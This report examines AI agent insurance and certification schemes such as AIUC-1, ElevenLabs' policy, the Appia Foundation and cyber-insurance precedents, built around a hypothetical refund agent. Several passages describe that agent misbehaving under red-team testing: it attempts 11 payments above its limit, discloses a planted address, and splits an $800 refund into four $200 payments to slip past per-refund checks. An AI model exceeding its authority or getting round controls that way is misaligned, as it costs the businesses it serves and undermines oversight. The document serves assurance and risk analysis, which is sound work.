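For the refund agent, the D003 evidence would be the tool settings, the limits of $200 per refund and $50,000 a day, and the logs. The settings should also show that software checks the details of each tool call before running it. Human approval of sensitive payments is supplementary, so an agent could meet D003 without it.

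For D004, testers try to make the agent exceed its authority, reach restricted information or make decisions outside its purpose. The company must keep a record of the tests, the findings and its repairs. In the earlier red-team exercise, the agent attempted 11 payments above its limit, and the payment software blocked them all. That result would seem to satisfy D003, because the limits worked, but D004 doesn't specify whether 11 blocked attempts are a pass or a failure.

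The results then inform three separate decisions. AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate, the retailer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and an insurer decides what to charge. The insurer may care more about the tested daily limit than about the certificate.

These requirements could also miss the most common kind of loss. If the agent refunds $80 for a sofa that the customer returned too late, it has used an approved tool within its limit, and it may have misapplied the policy without inventing anything. A tester could reasonably report no unauthorised tool calls for an agent that wrongly pays 5% of requests. To have that rate measured, the retailer would probably need to add wrong refunds to its own list of risks, which outside experts must then test under requirement C012.

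### Are the pass marks and test sets public?

Trout and colleagues say that certification depends on meeting benchmarks in standardised tests, but the July text of AIUC-1 contains no test questions or numerical pass marks. It names one benchmark, ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, which it gives as an example. It refers readers to AIUC's public registry for the full list of evidence and for which items are mandatory.

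Vendors might tune their agents to the tests, which is a good reason to keep the questions private but a much weaker reason to hide the pass marks. A buyer who knew that AIUC allowed two successful attacks in 1,000 could decide whether that was good enough without learning anything about the attacks.

The text contains one number that resembles a threshold. A company must decide which changes to its system need formal approval, and AIUC gives "+/-10% performance on evals" as an example. If that means ten percentage points, the refund agent's wrong payments could rise from 0.3% to just under 10.3%, or from about 600 a year to more than 20,000, without reaching the threshold. If it means a tenth of the current rate, a test of 2,000 requests is far too small to detect the change. A company that copied the example into its own rules would need to choose one meaning and a sample size that suits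 it.

### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first to have an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its platform to build agents that speak to customers, for example to answer support calls. The company reports more than three million such agents.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on documented failures such as invented answers and prompt injection. The company says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but it doesn't say how many the agents failed. Even if they had passed all of the roughly 417 tests in an average category, their true failure rate in that category could be as high as about 0.7% by the rule of three. That rate would apply to adversarial simulations, not to ordinary calls.

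AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs covers financial losses from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. Its announcement does not include the policy's limit, price or exclusions. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, but ElevenLabs may have bought less.

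It is also unclear who would pay a claim. In the announcement, Kvist says "leading insurers" offer the cover, and TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back it, but neither source names them.

It is also unclear which agents the policy covers. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that it applies to agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. Each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools, so tests of the platform are weak evidence about any one of the three million agents. ElevenLabs seems to accept this, because it offers customers a separate certification and says that an agent on its platform is at most 75% of the way to being certified. One customer's agent, which answers questions about property, was certified in four weeks. A customer whose agent isn't certified should ask in writing whether the policy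 covers it.

### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. If AIUC fails too many vendors, it will lose both certification customers and insurance business.

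AIUC also helps vendors prepare. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman explains that AIUC's team first identifies gaps, then works with the company to fix them, and then runs the tests. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. This help may well make the agents safer, but if the team advised a retailer to rely on a particular filter, it would have to criticize its own advice to report that the filter doesn't work.

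Outside firms such as Schellman audit the controls. This helps guard against false claims about the settings or logs, because the auditor would have to go along with them and has its own reputation to protect. But the vendor chooses the auditor, and AIUC can withdraw the auditor's accreditation. The auditor also doesn't run the technical tests, which matter most for estimating how often an agent fails.

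AIUC also states its commercial interest openly and tells financial institutions that certificates should never replace their own judgement. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". This is more candid than most marketing, but disclosure only helps buyers who can check the result some other way. Publishing pass marks and failure counts would help buyers more than another statement of interest.

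The best reply to the comparison with credit-rating agencies is that an insurer has its own money at stake. According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. A credit-rating agency did not have to repay investors when a bond it had rated defaulted, so the comparison is unfair to an evaluator that pays for its own mistakes.

How much AIUC would pay is uncertain. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says that AIUC earns a commission on policies that a partner insurer carries, plus a contingent commission that depends on how those policies perform. If so, AIUC has a real but limited stake. In an invented example, customers pay $1 million in premiums, and the certifier receives 20% of that plus 10% of any profit after commission and claims. In a year with $300,000 of claims, the certifier earns $250,000. If a forged-receipt exploit adds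 $2 million of claims, it still earns $200,000, while the insurer loses $1.5 million. The insurer might then end the arrangement, which would hurt the certifier much more than losing $50,000, but this would happen only after the damage had occurred.

Even an evaluator that carried all the risk would have a reason to be accurate only about the losses it insures. If the refund agent wrongly refuses thousands of honest customers, most will complain or shop elsewhere, and the insurer will pay nothing. The insurer's certificate could therefore be excellent evidence about large frauds but poor evidence about how the agent treats people.

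Armilla and Munich Re also have a stake in what they evaluate, but the conflict is less serious when an insurer tests a system only to set its own price. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money or its backers', and a competitor can undercut one that is too strict. The conflict gets worse when the insurer also sells the result as a badge, because other buyers then rely on it without having the insurer's information.

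### Paid claims

A record of claims on certified agents would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Insurers are already paying some AI claims under conventional policies, according to the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose May 2026 work CSIS cites. CSIS also describes the four specialist products, but doesn't report that any of them has paid a claim. According to the headline of Allianz's *AI Risk*, losses still lag behind the risk, and the insurer published a report on AI claims in November 2026.

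A lack of claims would not yet show that the tests work. If an insurer had 50 certified customers, each with a 1% chance of a large loss in a year, there would be a 61% chance of no large losses that year, even if the certificate had made no difference to their risk.

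## Have shared tests reduced losses in other industries?

AI insurance is too new to show whether testing reduces claims, but insurers have used shared tests to try to reduce losses from fires for more than a century, from car crashes for decades and from hacking more recently. Advocates of AI assurance cite these histories as evidence that common standards and insurance reinforce each other. They argue that standards help insurers identify safer customers, and that cheaper insurance gives customers a reason to meet the standards. The histories show that insurers can create tests that whole industries adopt, but there is much less evidence of how many losses the tests prevented.

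### Electrical safety

In 1893 the organisers of the Chicago World's Fair ran miles of new electrical wiring through buildings of plaster and jute. Fire insurers had considered refusing to cover the site, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Instead they hired William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect it, and insured the fair partly because of what he found. In 1894 Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago, backed by fire insurers and some equipment manufacturers, which later became UL.

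From 1906, manufacturers could put UL's label on products that met its standards. Engineers tested a sample, a council of outside experts reviewed the findings, and inspectors visited the factory to check that later batches matched the sample. UL also retested products at least once a year. About half of the products submitted passed. Manufacturers paid whether they passed or failed. UL took pride in not advising them on how to fix a failure, whereas AIUC helps vendors fix the problems it finds. UL became financially independent of the insurers in 1917. By 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month. It could do this because one sample is good evidence about thousands of nearly identical sockets.

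No law required the label at first, but it gradually gained legal force. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also founded, wrote model codes that refer to products listed by approved organisations such as UL, and public authorities then adopted them. Trout and colleagues give the example of the arc-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the current when it detects dangerous sparking. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required the device from 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that such devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

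That is a fall of 27%. If the devices prevent half of the electrical fires in the homes that have them, they would need to be in about 54% of homes to explain the whole fall. Electrical codes mainly affect new and rewired buildings, and old wiring probably causes a disproportionate share of fires, so the devices are unlikely to account for the whole fall. Wiring, appliances and the number of homes also changed over those 23 years. A convincing study would compare homes of the same age with and without the devices.

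UL's own accounts don't establish whether its tests reduced losses. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* notes that the 1893 fair ran without a major electrical fire, but that was one site over one season, with nothing to compare it with. *Engineering Progress* credits UL with preventing "untold thousands" of injuries and deaths, which is not a count. It also acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos does resist fire, but it later killed people who inhaled its dust, so a test can be right about one hazard and still help to spread another.

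### Fire and building-code ratings

The Insurance Services Office drafts policy forms and also rates communities. Its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a 1915 schedule, awards up to 105.5 points for emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date building codes. Property insurers use the scores to set prices, so homeowners in better-rated towns pay less. Trout and colleagues want a similar schedule for AI agents.

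The schedules give towns a financial reason to improve their inspection scores. Suppose a town of 10,000 homes could improve its score by spending $400,000 a year on its fire department. If insurers then cut each home's premium by $50 a year, residents would save $500,000, which is more than the town spent, even without counting the benefit of preventing fires. If the cut were only $30, residents would save $300,000, and the town would need some other reason to spend the money.

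Trout and colleagues say the discounts exist "because the schedules work". Their evidence is a National Institute of Building Sciences finding that adopting updated building codes brings $11 of benefits for every $1 of cost. This is strong support for building codes but weak evidence that the schedules work, because many towns would have updated their codes anyway. If nine towns in ten would have done so, only a tenth of the benefit is due to the schedule. Well-rated towns may also be richer and have newer houses, in which case an insurer can still use the rating to predict losses, even if the rating prevented very few of them.

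### Crash tests and monitored drivers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety now runs such tests. In a typical test, each car hits the same kind of barrier at the same speed, and instruments in a dummy record the forces on its body. Buyers can compare the results directly, so a manufacturer whose car does badly has a commercial reason to redesign it.

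Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers' crash ratings and their lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They probably contributed, but the figure can't show how much, because insurers began to fund the ratings only after the Second World War, and roads, seat belts and emergency medicine improved too. To isolate the effect of better designs, researchers would have to compare deaths in similar crashes between cars with good and poor ratings, adjusting for the car's weight and the driver's age.

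The evidence on monitoring drivers is better. Trout cites research by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman on American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up then became 30% safer. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would mix these two differences, though only the second was caused by monitoring.

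Suppose drivers who volunteer for monitoring would have had 8 accidents a year per 100 drivers without it, and other drivers have 11. Monitoring reduces the volunteers' rate by 30%, to 5.6. Someone who compared the two groups would find 49% fewer accidents among monitored drivers and could wrongly credit monitoring with the whole difference. If the insurer then made monitoring compulsory, expecting accidents to halve, they would fall by less than that.

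### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as those from hacking, is the closest precedent for AI. In both fields, the technology changes quickly, many customers depend on the same few suppliers, and attackers adapt to defences.

For years, cyber insurers assessed applicants mainly with long questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that these often missed how companies had set up their safeguards. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, without using it on its most important accounts. Joerg Proeve, a former executive at a cyber insurance agency, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that applicants ticked "yes" to this question and "half the time they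 didn't have it deployed properly". That proportion is one practitioner's recollection, so it is only a rough guide. Most premiums depended on revenue or industry, so a company could spend heavily on security without lowering its premium.

In 2020, attacks using ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, rose by 300% and the sums demanded by over 170%, according to Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023). The effect is visible in American insurers' loss ratios, which are claims as a percentage of premiums.

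| Year | Cyber loss ratio |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% |
| 2019 | 44.6% |
| 2020 | 66.9% |
| 2021 | 67% |
| 2022 | 45% |
| 2025 | 53.0% |

The figures for 2019 and 2020, from NAIC's *Cyber Supplement 2020 Report* (2021), cover the 20 largest insurance groups, while those for other years cover the wider market, so small differences between years mean little.

Insurers responded by raising prices and checking applicants' answers. Premiums across the market grew by 61% in 2021, according to the NAIC. The loss ratio barely changed that year, so claims must have grown almost as fast. In 2022 the ratio fell back to its 2019 level, so the stricter checks appear to have worked.

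Rising premiums could also explain the fall in the loss ratio. *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023) reports figures from the broker Aon showing that premiums rose by 50% in 2022, to $7.22 billion, which implies about $4.8 billion in 2021. The loss ratio was 67% in 2021 and 45% in 2022, so claims were about $3.2 billion in both years. The ratio fell because premiums rose while total claims stayed about the same. The new checks may still have helped, since claims might otherwise have risen and some of the extra premium came from additional cover, but the lower loss ratio isn't evidence that they did.

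Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, because companies sent staff home before securing their computers, and considers cyber insurers fairly good at pricing overall. In 2017, for instance, the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion without raising the loss ratio. The pandemic is a good explanation for the increase in attacks, but it doesn't excuse insurers for believing the questionnaires. Trout also accepts that a profitable market is little evidence that insurers charge each customer the right price. In 2020, the loss ratios of the 20 largest groups ranged from 24.6% to 114.1%. Some of that variation was probably luck, but some insurers may also have been much better at choosing customers.

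Insurers have since come under less pressure to check applicants' safeguards. Reinsurance News reports that the loss ratio rose by 4.3 points in 2025. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices had fallen for eight consecutive quarters by the spring of 2026. Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters find it harder to insist on safeguards when they are competing for customers. An applicant who dislikes a strict test can go to an insurer that doesn't require it. Trout and colleagues also think that ransomware losses would have been smaller if reinsurers had demanded multi-factor authentication earlier.

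Many cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously as well as asking questions. Proeve doubts that outside scans will work for AI. A scan can find an open network port or an expired security certificate, but it can't show what an AI agent has permission to do. For the furniture retailer's refund agent, an outsider could try a few prompt injections through the chat window but couldn't check the $200 limit or whether staff read the larger claims before approving them. Proeve adds that insurers have a reason not to look inside, because a client may later sue an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it.

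### Do better controls mean fewer claims?

Gallagher Re's comparison of outside scans with insurers' losses suggests that scans can help an insurer choose customers and set their premiums. The evidence on particular safeguards is weaker. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers often don't know which safeguards work best, partly because their claims records don't always show which ones a company had when it was attacked. The lawyers insurers supply to oversee an investigation sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the information helps somebody sue the client.

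Even complete records would leave the problem of selection, because safer companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that 1% of companies certified under Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme for basic security controls, claim each year, compared with 3% of uncertified companies (these rates are invented). An underwriter could offer certified companies a lower price whether the certificate made them safer or they were safer already. A government considering making the certificate compulsory would need to know whether it actually made companies safer.

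Researchers could compare how insurance claims changed at suppliers that got certified only because a large customer demanded it and at similar companies that faced no such demand. If claims fell by two-thirds in the first group and stayed level in the second, certification probably caused the drop. AI certificates will need the same kind of study, which will be much easier if insurers record from the start which controls each policyholder had and when.

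### The argument over "regulation by insurance"

Legal scholars have debated for years whether insurers make their customers safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article published by the Cato Institute, argue that insurers can do a regulator's job, sometimes with better information and stronger incentives than a government has. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven ways insurers do this, including risk-based pricing, research and conditions in contracts.

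Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the leading sceptics, argue that insurers mostly just offset the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. In an invented example, the retailer expects to lose $44,000 a year from its refund agent while uninsured. Once insured, it stops watching the refund totals, and the expected loss rises to $70,000. The insurer then requires a daily refund cap, which lowers the expected loss to $50,000. The cap prevents $20,000 of expected losses, but they are still $6,000 higher than they would be without insurance. Insurance counts as a safety measure only if it brings the expected loss below $44,000.

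Liability insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout cites research showing that insurers covering employment disputes concentrated on teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to treat staff fairly. In cyber insurance, lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder. This helps in defending a lawsuit but makes it harder to prevent the next attack.

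Trout replies that companies often take too little care to begin with. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay. A homeowner who fits a fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours, who pay nothing towards it, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every roof. In such cases insurers can get their customers to take more care. Trout expects them to do so mainly for catastrophic risks, when liability is clear and a specialised insurer has a lot to lose.

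American nuclear insurers inspect each plant and add a surcharge to the premium if the engineering is poor. Their ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index. This suggests the insurers can tell well-run plants from badly run ones, although their ratings were compared with other experts' judgements rather than with accidents.

Trout now works for AIUC, which would gain if more people accepted this argument, but he completed the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. He concedes that few studies are powerful enough to show whether taking out insurance reduces losses. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may manage some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars. Both sides want companies to report more about their safeguards and incidents. They disagree mainly about how much insurers would achieve with that information, and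 the historical evidence isn't good enough to settle the question.

### What AI lacks

Electrical hazards change more slowly than AI systems do. Bad wiring sparks in much the same way from one decade to the next, so a three-year gap between a UL standard and a code requirement did little harm. A retailer might replace its AI agent's model several times in three years. AI agents also differ from one another more than electrical products do. The label on one socket applies to every socket of that design, but a test of one refund agent doesn't cover another, even one built on the same model.

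Fires and car crashes are also hard to miss. Trout and colleagues point out that AI agents often fail without any visible sign, giving an answer that is plausible but wrong. If nobody checks, an $80 refund paid in error looks like one paid correctly. Even when a company notices a failure, it often has no legal duty to report it. Schwarcz and Wolff say the same secrecy held back cyber insurance, which at first covered mostly breaches of personal data because state laws required companies to disclose them.

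The third advantage was shared records. The Closed Claims Project used pooled data on medical malpractice claims to advise doctors, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to cut deaths sharply. Major cyber insurers set up a comparable body, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. AI insurers could pool data sooner. Trout and colleagues argue that a figure such as an agent's rate of invented answers neither helps attackers nor identifies customers, and that it goes out of date too quickly to be worth keeping secret. Pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, so insurers would have to keep collecting them alongside fresh test results.

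AI is easier to test than some older technologies. A red team can make 500 attempts on a refund agent in a few weeks, whereas nobody could stage 500 nuclear accidents. Shared tests are therefore most likely to reduce the agent's ordinary mistakes, which are frequent and can be found in the retailer's accounts. Forged receipts are much more like ransomware, because forgers will change their methods when a test becomes standard.

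## How could one assessment serve both auditors and underwriters?

An auditor and an underwriter can use the same test of the refund agent. The auditor uses it to decide whether the agent met a criterion, such as at most 10 wrong payments in 2,000 requests. The underwriter needs the failure rate, the conditions under which that rate holds, and the limits on what a failure can cost.

If the tester reports six wrong payments in 2,000 requests, the auditor can record that the agent met the criterion, and the underwriter can calculate an error rate of 0.3% and its confidence interval. The underwriter can't calculate either from a result of "passed" alone. The tester had to count the six payments anyway, so serving both readers mostly requires recording the same work more fully.

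An underwriter uses such evidence to work out how a system could fail, what conditions would cause each failure and what losses would follow, and then estimates how likely and how severe each one is (Dawson, 2026, *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*). Dawson argues that these estimates have to come from how the system behaves in use rather than from benchmarks, governance policies or past lawsuits, since the lawsuits mostly concern older and less autonomous systems. Dawson's employer, Armilla, benefits from this argument because it sells insurance priced on its own evaluations, but the argument fits the evidence that AI claims go out of date quickly.

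### A minimum shared record

AIUC advises financial institutions to keep a record of each assessment, including the system's configuration, the version of the criteria, any open findings and the events that should lead to a reassessment. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that outside evaluators of the most capable models disclose similar details: the system they tested, its tools and surrounding software, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. A minimum record for the refund agent could combine the two lists.

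| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Auditor's use | Underwriter's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Exact model, host, instructions and tools | Check that this is the system in use | Find other customers with the same model |
| Operating envelope | US customers, in English; $200 per refund and $50,000 a day without approval | Set the scope of the finding | Write policy conditions and estimate the largest loss |
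| Definition of failure | A payment that two experienced staff would have refused; wrong refusals counted separately | Match failures to criteria | Match failures to losses the policy covers |
| Method and sample | 2,000 random requests from a whole year; tester had payment logs and a test copy | Judge whether the method was adequate | Judge whether the rate will hold in use |
| Results | 6 wrong payments, or 0.3% (95% interval 0.14% to 0.65%) | Decide whether the agent met the criterion | Estimate frequency |
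| Findings | 11 attempts to pay above the limit, all blocked; one planted address disclosed | Identify unmet criteria | Look for signs of rare, large losses |
| Fixes | New returns policy; order tool limited to the customer's own orders; successful retest | Close the findings | Adjust the price or conditions |
| Expiry and triggers | One year, or a change to the model, limits, memory or market | Schedule the next audit | Decide when to review the policy |

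Two auditors could correctly reach opposite findings from the same result if their criteria are worded differently. Six wrong payments would meet a criterion that sets a limit of 10 in the sample, but not one that requires good evidence that the true rate is below 0.5%.

Auditors and underwriters may also treat the same finding differently. An auditor could accept the 11 blocked payments as proof that the limit works, while an underwriter should also treat them as a warning about the model.

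A record also needs a current status. AIUC's list includes the status (approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment) and the name of the person accountable for the system. The Cloud Security Alliance, in its guidelines for model providers, calls for an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. An underwriter who receives a ten-month-old result should be able to see whether the retailer has since suspended the agent.

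### The exposure behind the test

To price a policy, the underwriter also needs to know how much damage the agent could do before someone stops it. AIUC suggests that financial institutions track the number and type of financial actions an agent can take, the maximum value and speed of its transactions, the sensitive records it can reach, and the time staff need to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. AIUC proposed these measures to help authorities monitor risk across the financial system, but they would suit an insurer equally well.

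For an agent without a daily cap, a rough upper limit is:

largest loss = payments per hour × largest payment × hours until somebody stops the agent

If the refund agent can make 500 payments an hour of up to $200 each, and staff take 20 hours to notice a fraud, the retailer could lose 500 × $200 × 20, or $2 million. An alarm that cut that time to two hours would reduce the possible loss to $200,000.

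An auditor may be satisfied that an alarm exists and that somebody is responsible for answering it, but the underwriter needs to know how many hours the response takes. A tester could measure this by sending a burst of suspicious refunds through the test copy on a Saturday night, without warning the staff on duty, and timing their response. The test would give the auditor evidence that the alarm works and the underwriter a figure for the formula.

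### Crosswalks

Existing schemes won't all adopt one record soon, so people have looked for ways to connect them as they are. The easiest is a crosswalk, a table that maps one standard's requirements to another's. A company that has met one standard can use the table to see which parts of the other it has probably already met.

Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) maps 72 items in NIST's framework to Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework. In this crosswalk, a control directly meets 47 items and partly meets the other 25. Saxton drafted it with AI assistance, reviewed it the next day, and rated confidence in the mapping as high for 62 items and medium for 10.

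Those confidence ratings cover whether two requirements match, but not how strong a company's evidence is for either one. This is the main weakness of crosswalks. For example, a crosswalk might match control 6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 with requirement D004 of AIUC-1, since both concern testing. The retailer could meet much of 6.2.4 with a documented plan for testing its agent, while D004 requires outsiders to attack the agent. The results of those attacks would be good evidence for 6.2.4, but the plan would be almost no evidence for D004.

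A more useful crosswalk would show the direction in which each match works and the kind of evidence it relies on: a written policy, a system setting, the company's own test or an outside test. An underwriter could then ignore any match that relies only on a written policy.

Matches also get weaker when people chain crosswalks. About 65% of Saxton's matches are direct. If a second crosswalk, from Saxton's framework to another standard, had the same share of direct matches and the two shares were independent, only about 43% of NIST's items would match directly at both steps.

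### Composite ratings and the STAR registry

A composite rating combines several results into one score, much as fire insurers' schedules do for towns. A single score would be convenient for busy buyers, but it discards the information an underwriter needs most.

Suppose a rating averages four scores, for management, security, accuracy and payment controls. One agent scores 95 on the first three but 35 on payment controls, because it has no daily cap. Another agent has a cap and scores 80 on all four. Both are rated 80, but the forged-receipt exploit costs the first agent's owner $20,000 a year on average, compared with at most $1,000 for the second agent's owner. The rating is also misleading for an auditor, because a high average can hide a failure on a criterion that every agent must pass.

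Better weights might help, but setting them would require the missing data on how test scores relate to claims.

A registry can list separate results in one place without combining them. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its STAR registry could add the AIUC-1 trustmark to their listing if they held an AIUC-1 certificate. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer may now find a vendor's security questionnaire, management certificate and agent trustmark together, and can decide how much each matters.

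This is better than an average, but a trustmark shows only that AIUC issued a certificate, so an underwriter would still have to ask the vendor for the failure counts. The company displays the mark on its own listing, but the tests cover particular agents, so a buyer dealing with a vendor of five agents should check which of them AIUC certified. The alliance is also one of the technical contributors to AIUC-1, so its decision to display the mark is a weaker outside endorsement.

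### A shared vocabulary for incidents

Schemes could also agree on how to describe failures. AIUC proposes that companies classify each incident, including near misses, by its source, what went wrong, the consequence, how and how quickly it was detected, the configuration and suppliers involved, the control that limited the loss, and the correction.

Suppose a customer talks the refund agent into attempting an $800 refund, and the payment software blocks it for exceeding the payment limit. The retailer would record malicious use as the source, an unauthorised action as the failure, avoided harm as the consequence and the payment limit as the control that worked. An auditor could use this entry as evidence that the control worked in real use. An underwriter with many such entries could estimate how often people attack these agents and how often the limit holds.

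The larger benefit would come if testers used the same categories as claims departments. An insurer could then check whether agents that made many unauthorised tool calls in testing later led to many claims for unauthorised payments.

People may apply shared categories differently. One person might record the outdated returns policy that caused most of the refund agent's wrong payments as a data failure, and another as a configuration failure. Incident counts are also hard to compare without the number of decisions behind them. A retailer with 40 incidents in 2 million decisions has a rate of 2 per 100,000, while one with 10 in 100,000 has a rate five times as high. Even these rates can't be compared fairly if some companies don't look for mistakes, because those companies will record fewer incidents.

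### Where a supplier's evidence stops

Evidence pass-through means that a downstream company reuses evidence its supplier has already produced. A retailer that rents a model has good reason to want this, because it can't see how the developer trained the model, and 1,000 retailers shouldn't each have to pay to repeat the developer's tests.

A supplier's result remains valid for the retailer's system as long as nothing the retailer adds or changes could alter it. In the refund agent example, some of the hypothetical results would carry over much better than others.

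| Supplier's evidence | Does it carry over? | What the retailer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The host encrypts stored conversations | Yes, with the same service and settings | Copies the retailer makes, such as exported logs |
| The supplier's filter catches 99% of instructions hidden in text | Only for text, and only with the filter on | Instructions hidden in receipts and photographs |
| The model invents 1% of answers to general questions | No, because customers ask about this retailer's returns policy | Answers about the returns policy |
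| The model completes 99% of individual steps correctly | No, because a refund takes several steps | Whole refund decisions |

The last row shows that an accurate number can be misleading. Suppose a refund takes four steps: finding the order, reading the receipt, looking up the policy and making the decision. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all four succeed 96.1% of the time (0.99⁴). About 7,900 of the retailer's 200,000 yearly requests would then contain at least one mistake, rather than the 2,000 a 1% error rate might suggest. Many of those mistakes could be harmless, since the retailer's own test found wrong payments in only 0.3% of requests. The supplier's figure could therefore make the agent look either better or worse than it is.

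Because suppliers replace their models, a shared record should also identify the supplier's evidence by version and expiry date. Insurers can use these references to see which policyholders depend on the same model. If 1,000 policyholders cite the same supplier's report, one error in it would affect the insurer's estimates for all of them.

### The Appia Foundation

The most ambitious attempt to organise this kind of reuse began on 17 June 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched the Appia Foundation. Appia plans to write public specifications for assessing AI models, systems, applications and processes. It has 13 founding members:

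- six companies that use AI in industry, networks or payments: Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens
- four that supply models, platforms or computing: Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
- two from testing, certification and AI governance: Nemko and Naaia
- one from insurance: Armilla

Anthropic, one of the three largest suppliers of models to businesses, is not a founding member. Armilla arranges policies on behalf of insurers, so the group doesn't yet include a company whose main business is paying claims.

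The specifications will have two layers. Requirements and Guidance will cover what a system or company has to achieve, and Assessment Enablement will cover how an assessor evaluates it. The first layer might require the refund agent to make no payment beyond its authority. The second might specify how many attempts a tester should make, which logs the tester needs, and whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. AIUC-1's requirement for testing tool calls leaves that last point open.

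According to Nemko Digital (2026), part of one of the founding members, the specifications are meant to define what an assessor is examining, which company is responsible for which part, and testable criteria for what counts as good. If they succeed, a buyer could tell from a supplier's report whether it covers the model, the application or the installed system.

The design is modular, so each company would use only the specifications that fit its role. The model's developer would provide evidence about the model, the payment company about the payment software, and the retailer about its instructions and staff. Each could then pass its evidence to the next.

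This should save a lot of repeated work, but it could leave gaps between the modules. Suppose the developer shows that the model uses tools correctly, the payment company shows that its software blocks any refund above $200, and the retailer shows that its returns policy is up to date. A customer asks for $800, and the agent pays four refunds of $200 on the same order. Every component has met its own criteria, but the retailer has lost $800. Appia's specifications would need to make clear who must test the complete system.

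The Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain* also says that the foundation claims no regulatory authority and that meeting its specifications won't make a company legally compliant. The foundation intends to build on ISO/IEC's standards, not compete with them. It promises only criteria from which others could build certification schemes, and has left its steering committee to decide whether it will develop or own schemes itself.

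These limits are sensible, but even with finished specifications, somebody else would have to turn them into a scheme and find competent assessors to run it.

Appia's members write the specifications in working groups, and ten of the 13 founders make or use AI systems that the criteria could cover. These founders know how such systems work, but they have a reason to prefer criteria that their own products already meet. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. The finished specifications will be free to read, but following them in full may require ISO/IEC standards that are published under separate terms.

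In its June roadmap, Nemko Digital promised a full white paper and detailed specifications in August 2026, followed by a webinar, a newsletter and an autumn conference or roundtable. By early December, no detailed specifications appeared to be public, so it is too early to judge them.

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said at the launch that AI systems become more insurable as assessors judge them against credible, shared criteria. This is true if the criteria require companies to report measured results, including how often the agent failed and in how many attempts. If a company can conform by showing only that it has a process for testing payments, the underwriter will learn little more than it would from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

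OpenAI hopes that Appia's shared technical language will let institutions in different countries trust each other's work. Shared language probably won't be enough, because the results of the joint tests by Singapore and South Korea differed widely even though the tasks and settings were shared.

### Which parts should everyone share?

If all assessors follow one specification, they may all miss the same fault. Suppose 1,000 retailers use refund agents that accept a certain kind of forged receipt, and only one of five testing firms tests for this. If each firm tests 200 retailers in its own way, 200 retailers will learn of the weakness. If all five firms use one firm's method, chosen at random, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 retailers will learn of it and an 80% chance that none will.

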